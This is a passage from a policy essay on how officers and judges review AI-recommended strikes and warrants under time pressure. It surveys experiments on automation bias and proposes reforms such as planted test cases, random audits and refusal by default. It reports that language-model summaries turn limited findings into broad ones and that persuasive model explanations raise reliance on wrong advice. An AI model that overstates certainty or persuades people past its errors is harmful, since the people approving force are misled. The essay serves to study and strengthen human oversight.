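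Later experiments on uncrewed vehicles give this explanation some support. In these experiments, "transparency" means showing how the software reached its advice. Tatasciore and Loft found that more transparency helped people use the advice accurately but didn't remove the harm from the shorter deadline. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could accept a small penalty to check the advice with a calculator. Those who saw more of the software's workings checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. They may have treated reading an explanation as a substitute for checking the advice.

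A confidence score is shorter, but it may not help either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. People were better at deciding when to follow its advice if they were shown how it had reached that advice, but not if they were shown how confident it was. The officer's confidence score of 87 out of 100 may therefore be taking up space that could go to a fact about the building.

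Staged disclosure lets the approver choose how much to read. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar by letting people choose between a sparse and a fuller display. In the first of its two experiments, with 73 students and 150 missions, people chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, and having the choice didn't make them more accurate.

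They opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would have worse consequences. That is a problem for an army that relies on officers to ask for the full file. The strike on the warehouse would be a terrible mistake, but the night-time trucks and suspicious phone call make the case look easy.

### Making the approver decide first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is an influential study of making people think before they see a machine's answer. In an online experiment, 199 people replaced an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait, or click to ask for the suggestion. These obstacles reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, but people liked them less than getting the suggestion immediately. People who enjoy hard thinking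 benefited most.

Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure were still less likely to accept poor advice from an AI when they had to answer before seeing it, but they took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Among the half of participants who relied most on the AI, the score on hard puzzles under time pressure was 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The other half took longer without becoming more accurate. An army could use this finding to require an initial answer only from officers who accept nearly every recommendation, though the analysis of the two halves was exploratory and needs repeating.

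People who decide first also become harder to correct. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a system that showed its advice only when it differed from a person's answer. When the AI was wrong, people had first answered correctly in 74 per cent of cases, and they kept 84 per cent of those answers after seeing the AI's advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer 41 per cent of the time. Overall, they did not perform significantly differently from people who always saw the advice.

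That trade-off may still be a good one for approving force. If an operator wrongly refuses to bomb a warehouse, the military can usually look again and strike later, but wrongly approving the strike kills the bakers inside. The trade-off is much worse for a Patriot crew facing a real missile.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues argue in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that hiding the recommendation completely would go too far. Their participants seemed to study the supporting information more closely without a recommendation, but the extra information improved their decisions only when they had one.

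The approver needs independent information, whether they decide before or after seeing the program's score. If the program that recommended the strike also chose the photograph and the four lines of reasons, an officer who decides before seeing the score will probably still agree with the recommendation.

### Highlights and opposing arguments

Highlighting the important passages in a file should let an approver read less, but it can't draw attention to passages the software failed to flag. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested highlighting in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative and an AI highlighted the words behind its answer. Across those tasks and a set of law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

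Offering an alternative answer doesn't necessarily fix this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions where the model was unsure. This improved people's accuracy on the 46 questions where the model's preferred answer was right, but didn't meaningfully improve it on the 76 where that answer was wrong. The researchers also split questions into smaller parts, which people answered without seeing the model's answers. That method didn't show the same lopsided pattern. An army could copy it by asking the officer "Who uses the ground floor?" before asking for approval.

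Disagreement helps more when somebody argues for it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people took advice from panels of AI advisers. They felt strong pressure to conform when the panel was unanimous, and less when a minority dissented. This is a reason to be careful with several programs that read the same database, since all of them might have classified the school in Minab as a military building.

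In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested a situation closer to the approver's. Judges answered difficult questions about a long text they hadn't read, relying on people who had read it and could reveal short quotations. Judges were correct 84 per cent of the time when one reader argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and 74 per cent of the time when they heard from only one reader, who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were correct 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for judges who heard no arguments.

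These judges had much longer than three minutes, and the questions had definite answers in the text. But this is still better evidence for putting both sides in a summary than the Navy's test of its for-and-against panel, which didn't measure the panel's effect separately. The main benefit may come before the approver reads anything, because an analyst or program assigned to argue against the warehouse strike would have a reason to search 10,000 words for the bakery.

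### Summaries written by language models

A language model can read the whole warehouse file in seconds, which no officer can, but it can also make a weak case sound convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's predictions alone with the same predictions accompanied by a language model's explanations. People relied on the AI more when they had an explanation, but much of the increase came from trials in which the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed.

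The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower. Many were probably just reading more text, but an auditor who saw only the timestamps might have thought they were checking more carefully.

Models also leave out qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to turn a limited finding into a broad one. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Newer models may do better, and scientific papers differ from intelligence files, but such omissions are dangerous for an approver. If a summary drops "may" from "the vans may belong to a bakery", or "one source" from "one source reported rockets in March", the approver can't see that the claim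 is uncertain.

Mastrianni and colleagues gave their trauma clinicians a summary without a recommendation, from a simulated AI that organised the patient's details and marked abnormal signs. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times those without any AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the display also gave a recommendation, the odds were 1.8 times those without AI, a statistically significant improvement. But the difference between the two displays wasn't significant, so the recommendation may not be the reason for the improvement. One surgical resident worried that the summary could emphasise the wrong information.

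None of these experiments compared how many bad recommendations people caught using a language model's summary with how many they caught using the raw file under the same deadline. An army could run part of that test without approvers by having the model summarise old files that contain a known reason to refuse, then counting how many summaries include that reason.

### Why people miss rare errors

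Airport screeners look for weapons in thousands of bags that contain none. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, so screeners are more likely to miss the few weapons there are. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated the effect with volunteers who looked for a tool in pictures crowded with other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

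Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". People made far fewer mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder pictures, a chance to correct didn't remove the problem.

Experts doing their normal work show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

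The table applies the tool-search figures to the invented army's 240 recommendations a day.

| Share of recommendations that are bad | Bad ones a day | Share missed | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 7% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 24 | 16% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 30% | 0.7 |

Better software still means fewer bad strikes, but officers catch a smaller share of the bad recommendations that remain. At the 5 per cent error rate in the original example, they would miss about two to four of the 12 bad recommendations each day. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the tools were always somewhere in the image, while the bakery note isn't in the summary.

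Trust in the machine adds to the problem, and a few correct suggestions at the start can be enough to create that trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

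Checking every item equally may be a poor way to handle time pressure when most items are sound. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. These were design workshops and didn't measure which approach caught more mistakes. Concentrating on borderline scores also would not have helped with the warehouse, which scored 87.

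### Tests on soldiers and cadets

Few experiments on AI advice use people with military training. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) began with the public, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, while those with the least were slightly inclined to distrust it.

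Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at the US Army's West Point academy and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9 per cent. These figures understate the risk because about half of that advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

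Cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as thoroughly tested as for those still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. This may be due to West Point's training or to the kind of student it admits. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when more people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That count seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, so it may not show strong distrust of AI.

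Neither survey isolates the effect of time. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, but the researchers also varied how much of the aircraft was visible. A cadet who did worse in a harder round may have done so because of the shorter time or the poorer view.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, varied time on its own. At Belgium's Royal Military Academy, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent of those where it put civilians or infrastructure at risk but offered a military gain.

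The researchers expected the short deadline to make people rely more on the AI, but they reported no effect of time or advice on how often people attacked. This doesn't show that a four-second review is safe, because an approver can make more mistakes without attacking more often, and the researchers didn't report how often the AI was wrong or how often people followed it.

Participants felt less responsible when they had AI, with average ratings of 69 compared with 75 without it, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings also fell from 73 to 71 when they had less time. Both changes are small, though the participants knew that their decisions would not kill anyone.

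### From volunteers to real approvers

The error rates in these experiments don't apply to a real army. The AI in the aircraft survey was wrong about half the time, and the vehicle adviser a quarter of the time, because researchers need enough mistakes to analyze. Volunteers soon learn to distrust an adviser that is wrong so often, but an officer who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations has less reason to be suspicious. The experiments may well underestimate the share of bad advice that officers would approve.

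The evidence conflicts on whether higher stakes make people more careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people checked more often and rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that better pay for correct answers reduced overreliance. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), by contrast, people deferred more to a wrong AI when the stakes were higher, though the difference was only a trend. In that experiment, people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more good advice.

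The conflict may arise because the people with a calculator, or a route they could trace, were able to act on their worry by checking. A frightened person who can't check anything may prefer to share the blame with a machine. An officer with a half-page summary and three minutes is closer to the person who can't check, however much he cares about the people in the building.

Real approvers also work under pressures that no volunteer faced. No one pressed the pathologists to find more tumours, and the clinicians had no friends under fire. However, an experienced officer may know the town and recognise a bakery's delivery pattern. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied less on the AI, but experience only partly protected the radiologists.

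Asking approvers whether they check properly is not enough to establish that they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI described prioritizing the task over understanding the AI's work when time was short. Some deliberately chose to check less. Others didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking, and some kept working with the AI without thinking about its output.

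## Rules proposed to protect review time

People who don't notice they have stopped checking are unlikely to start again on their own, so most proposed reforms make checking harder to skip by adding a written step, a delay, a test or a second reader. Hardly anyone has tried these reforms on real approvals of force, and much of the evidence comes from courts, laboratories and clinics.

### Written reasons

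In 2019 the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Utah, and the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers proposed that judges explain in writing why they approved a search warrant. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, a judge would have had to highlight, copy or write out the part of the affidavit that showed probable cause. In a year of records, judges had approved nearly 300 warrants in under 30 seconds each. About a third of those were for simple blood draws, but a judge also approved a six-page request to enter a suspected drug house in 27 seconds.

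The courts opposed the idea. Michael Drechsel, the assistant state court administrator, said the real question was whether judges were approving warrants without probable cause, and that the courts hadn't seen this happen. District Judge Todd Shaughnessy said that an officer may phone the judge beforehand, and that one crime scene can lead to as many as 70 affidavits that differ by only a sentence or two. Steven Burton, of the defence lawyers' association, replied that a judge who approves a sound warrant without reading it carefully is right only by chance.

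Drechsel chose the right measure, but defendants rarely challenge warrants, so courts had little chance to see the bad ones. Shaughnessy's example isn't much of an obstacle either, because a judge could mark the one new sentence in each of the 70 affidavits.

Representative Brian King planned to sponsor the bill, but nobody had drafted it when the Tribune reported on it, and there seems to be no public record that he introduced it. Legislators did pass a bill on forced entry into homes, by 69 votes to 0 in the House and 22 to 0 in the Senate, according to Libertas Institute's *HB 124*. Since 2022, Utah has banned no-knock warrants for misdemeanours. Such limits reduce the harm a bad approval can do, but they don't ensure that anyone reads the affidavit.

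Boilerplate could easily defeat a rule that requires written reasons. Utah's judges already let the system copy officers' wording into warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues found numerous warrants with missing addresses, bad grammar or confusing passages, most often where the judge seemed to have let the system copy the text. If the software also offered a ready-made paragraph of reasons, judges would probably accept it, and a language model could make each paragraph sound specific to the case.

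The rule is more likely to work if judges must mark the decisive sentences themselves, without suggestions from the software. Courts could then look for judges who always mark the same line of the template. Utah officers filed 42 requests on an average day in January 2020. At one minute per request, the marking would have taken 42 minutes of judges' time that day across the whole state.

Asking for reasons to approve would have helped less in the warehouse example, because the officer could have copied "trucks at night" from the summary without learning about the bakery. A form that asked for the best reason to refuse, and where the officer looked for it, would be more useful because an officer who had seen only the summary couldn't honestly fill it in.

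An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, proposes a spoken check. It describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI has recommended, with 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. The legal officer would then ask five questions. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and the last is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?"

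Five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer, so the exchange could soon become a formality. The first and last questions are still useful, because an honest answer to either could stop the strike. But the commander would need permission to take the ten extra seconds.

### Time floors and hourly caps

No police, court or military rule seems to set a time floor for approving force, or a cap on approvals per hour. Utah's Rule 40, which Blue to Gold's *Utah Search Warrant Guide* explains for police officers, requires probable cause supported by an oath, but no minimum reading time. In 2018 a defendant argued that a warrant issued in under five minutes deserved scepticism, and a Utah appeals court was unpersuaded. (The judge apparently knew the facts already from an earlier request.)

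Rules about timing more often push people to hurry than protect their time for review. The Cove's article suggests a second approver for the riskiest AI-recommended strikes, but asks each unit to set a maximum delay for that person, not a minimum. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite research on the "six-month list", which pressures American federal judges to finish old cases. The list speeds up their decisions but probably lowers the quality somewhat.

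Medicine shows that a cap is workable. American federal rules limit anyone who screens cervical smears for cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That allows just under five minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories to treat the limit as a target, a sensible precaution because a manager could otherwise demand 100 slides from everyone.

The usual objection to a minimum review time is that reviewers may not spend it reading. De Figueiredo and colleagues argue that a timer for judges would keep police officers waiting longer but might not make the judges read for longer. A judge could open the affidavit, answer email until the button unlocked, and then click it.

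A little evidence supports a delay. In the meal-planning experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, a forced wait was one of three obstacles that together made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong suggestions. But those volunteers had nothing else to do while they waited, unlike a judge on call or a duty officer, who has other work.

A minimum review time would also make the records less useful. Researchers discovered Utah's 43-second approvals because the software let judges approve at any time. With a three-minute minimum, every review would appear to last at least three minutes, and researchers could no longer use the timestamps to identify judges who had skipped the reading. An army might learn more by leaving the button unlocked and sending every very fast approval to a second reader before anyone acts on it.

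A cap can fail in the same way, since an officer who may approve 12 strikes an hour could approve them all in the first ten minutes. Its main benefit is to limit what the officer's superiors can demand. Under that cap, the two officers in the warehouse example could approve at most 144 strikes in their 12 hours of review time. A commander who wanted all 240 approved would have to find more officers, because pressing the two on duty to work faster would not raise the limit.

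### Planted test cases

Airports use threat image projection to keep X-ray screeners alert. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test and removes the picture, and the screener checks the bag again. The software also displays a message if the screener misses it. Over months, the airport learns how often each person finds the planted threats.

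Planted images might counter the tendency to miss rare errors by making threats less rare and giving screeners the feedback that Utah's judges lack. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that several remedies for the problem failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback helped. After the practice, people stayed more willing to report a target even when targets became rare again. The mammogram study shows that planting can also measure how often reviewers miss targets, because the clinic would not otherwise have known how many cancers its radiologists were missing.

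The evidence doesn't show that planted images make screeners better at finding weapons unlike those in the software's library. Screeners may also learn to recognise planted images by their artificial look. If an army planted only obvious mistakes, such as a woman on a list of male militants, its reviewers would get excellent scores, but the army wouldn't learn whether they could catch subtler mistakes, such as confusing brothers who share a phone.

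A planted recommendation needs safeguards that an airport doesn't, since a screener who misses a fake bomb harms nobody. A safe version for strikes would need at least these:

1. The officer sees a believable place and story, but the record contains no coordinates that a weapon could use.
2. Each approval goes to a separate system, which releases an order only if the recommendation is on a list of genuine ones. If the list fails, the system releases nothing.
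3. The screen reveals the test as soon as the officer decides, before the officer can telephone or radio anyone.
4. The test staff remove the case from every database afterwards, so that nobody finds it years later and takes it for a real target.

The list in the second safeguard should name the genuine cases rather than the fake ones. If the software checked only for known fakes, one missing entry could result in an aircraft attacking an invented target.

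Officers who discuss a planted case during the review could still prompt real people to act, as the radio chain in Uruzgan did, so someone outside the room has to know about each test and be able to stop it. If an army can't guarantee all this, it should plant cases only in planned targeting, where hours or days separate an approval from a strike.

An officer could also mistake a real recommendation for a test and approve it carelessly. The army can reduce this risk by attaching consequences to failed tests, which gives the officer a reason to take every case seriously. It also needs to plant sound recommendations alongside bad ones, because otherwise an officer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

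Suppose the army adds 12 planted bad cases a day to its 240 recommendations, which already contain 12 real errors. Bad cases would rise from 5 to 9.5 per cent of the total, and each officer would see 120 planted cases in 20 working days. If an officer missed 30 per cent of them, the officer's true miss rate would probably lie between 22 and 38 per cent, which is precise enough to tell a careful officer from one who approves everything.

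### Refusal when time runs out

Under one proposed rule, a recommendation lapses if nobody has properly reviewed it by the deadline. Courts already apply this idea to arrests. An amendment that the Utah State Courts published for comment would require a judge to release an arrested person after 24 hours without a finding of probable cause, unless the officer could show that an emergency or another extraordinary circumstance had caused the delay. Officials in Xinjiang followed the opposite default and sent people to camps if they hadn't had time to clear them.

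If the two officers spent ten minutes on each case, they would finish 72 a day and the other 168 would lapse. On average, the lapsed cases would include about eight of the 12 bad recommendations and about 160 good ones. The rule would therefore prevent bad strikes mainly by reducing the total number of strikes, and commanders would hate it. But they would also see at once that they had only about a third of the reviewers they needed, a shortage that three-minute approvals hide.

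Officers might respond by approving dozens of cases just before the deadline. A record of when each case was approved would reveal this, and the army could send the last-minute approvals back. Analysts might also resubmit every lapsed recommendation the next morning until it was approved. That is acceptable if each case gets a full review, but a growing backlog would put officers under the same pressure as before. An army could limit the backlog by making analysts choose which cases to resubmit.

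The default when review time runs out can't be the same everywhere, since a Patriot crew that holds fire may lose the people it is protecting.

### Staged disclosure and full review of a sample

Staged disclosure depends on officers asking for the file, and the volunteers who could open a fuller display did so no more often when a mistake would have serious consequences. A rule could therefore require officers to open the file in some cases, such as when the evidence is old, people live nearby or an analyst has recorded a doubt.

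The Cove's article proposes a weaker version, which would flag recommendations if their data came from an ally or has no known origin, or if the model that produced them changed recently. The flag would add paperwork and could trigger a later review, but it wouldn't delay the strike. Like the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, the flag could soon become routine if it appeared on most targets.

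Even compulsory opening will miss cases that look easy, such as the warehouse. A random sample can catch some of these because it doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. Each day a computer picks, say, 12 of the 240 recommendations after the officers have decided but before any aircraft leaves. A different officer then reads the whole file and watches the video for each one. Nobody can predict which cases the computer will pick, so any careless approval might be discovered.

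De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest something similar for judges. A second judge could review everything a colleague decided during one randomly chosen hour, or judges could go over past warrants with prosecutors, police and defence lawyers. These sessions could also use records of what each search found, giving judges some of the feedback they now lack. Research on auditing, including tax audits, suggests that people take more care when they expect an outside check, so it is reasonable to guess that judges would too.

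They also propose panels of magistrates for no-knock warrants, compulsory review by a prosecutor or police chief for some requests, and judges who specialise in warrants. Their findings give some support to specialisation, since judges who had been prosecutors took about two minutes longer over a warrant than other judges and were less likely to approve it. Writing warrants and defending them in court may teach people where the weak points are, though other differences between the judges could explain the result.

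A sample catches few errors directly. With 12 bad recommendations a day, a 5 per cent sample would usually contain at most one, and often none. After 20 days, though, the army would have 240 complete reviews, enough to tell whether about 5 per cent or 15 per cent of its approved strikes were bad. It could also use the real mistakes found in those reviews to build planted cases.

The table compares the staff each rule would require for 240 recommendations a day. Every row includes the officers' ordinary reviews, which take three minutes each unless the rule changes that. Each officer is assumed to have six usable hours a day. The times for writing reasons, preparing tests and opening files are invented.

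| Rule | Staff hours a day | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes each, no extra rule | 12 | 2 |
| One more minute to write a reason | 16 | 3 |
| Cap of 12 approvals an hour | 20 | 4 |
| Time floor of ten minutes | 40 | 7 |
| 12 planted cases, each taking 20 minutes to prepare | 16.6 | 3 |
| Refusal by default, ten minutes each | 12 (168 cases lapse) | 2 |
| Staged disclosure, with 24 files opened for 15 minutes each | 16.8 | 3 |
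| Full review of 12 random cases, 90 minutes each | 30 | 5 |
| Full file for every case, 82 minutes each | 328 | 55 |

In the time the ten-minute floor would take, the army could use written reasons, planted cases and the random sample together, which need about 39 hours. That looks like a better use of the time, because the floor gives officers minutes they may not use, while the planted cases and the sample would show whether officers are using their review time.

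### What current weapons rules require

None of the main international or American rules on autonomous weapons sets a minimum review time. The American rule, the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment fixed for every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it reissued the directive.

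A flexible standard has an advantage, since no single review time would suit both intercepting a missile and striking a warehouse. But neither an officer nor an inspector can tell from the word "appropriate" whether 45 seconds is too short.

The directive does include a limited form of refusal by default. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. This rule limits how long the weapon may act, but not how quickly a person may approve the target. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it arguably doesn't cover a program that only recommends targets.

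The Pentagon doesn't seem to have replaced the 2023 text. In July 2026 Just Security published an article arguing that the text's definitions needed an update. The article sorts weapons by how much control an operator has over finding, tracking and attacking a target. On that scale, an officer is "in the loop" whether they approve two targets an hour or 80.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed in June 2026, would write the phrase about appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's bill would close a larger gap by extending the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps develop targets or recommends attacks. Neither bill, as these accounts describe it, sets a review time. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough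 to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls the House bill a start and proposes a further rule. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to the software's suspension for comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. The idea comes from software companies that stop releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed limit. The Red Cross has likewise recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or safety.

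Such a rule would have applied to Maven after Minab. The military would surely object, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and an enemy could invent atrocities to get the system switched off. Requiring credible evidence and limiting the suspension to similar missions would partly address these objections. After Minab, the Pentagon could have kept intercepting missiles while it stopped attacking fixed sites whose records were old.

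The United Nations talks have produced nothing firmer. Before states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explained that they would discuss what could become the basis of an agreement on autonomous weapons. At the meeting, they agreed to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weakened text, which left open whether future measures would be binding, to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also named those two countries.

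Even a binding treaty might not apply to the approvals described here, because negotiators have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. With Lavender and Maven, a person did intervene, however briefly. According to The Cove's article, 42 states asked for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. That requirement could apply to a 20-second check if the states defined control by what the person is able to verify.

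### The cost of delay

Armies object that every added minute of review gives the enemy time to shoot or escape. For troops under fire the objection is plainly right, because some of them would die if a rule made them wait ten minutes for air support. Political leaders mostly want more speed, too. In June 2026 President Trump directed the American military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

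The argument for speed is much weaker for search warrants. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) points out that American police can search without a warrant in an emergency, when lives or evidence are at risk, so the requests that reach a judge are mostly ones that can wait a little. Drink-driving cases are an exception, but alcohol leaves the blood slowly enough that ten more minutes would seldom change the test result much.

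Many military targets can also wait. The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and Obama took an average of 58 days to approve a target. Even a man at home for the night will usually still be there ten minutes later. Some targets move, and surprise can matter on the first day of a war, but planners usually know that date well in advance.

An army could therefore keep a fast queue for urgent cases and apply the stricter rules to everything else. If 24 of the 240 recommendations were urgent and got three minutes each, while the other 216 got ten, the reviews would take about 37 hours a day, compared with 40 if all of them got ten minutes. The fast queue would do little to solve the staffing problem, but it would answer the objection about delay.

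Commanders would be tempted to call everything urgent, as some apparently did when they bypassed the warnings before Minab for "expediency". The officer who puts a case in the fast queue should have to record when the target is expected to move or attack. If the aircraft takes off six hours later, an auditor can see that there was time to read the file.
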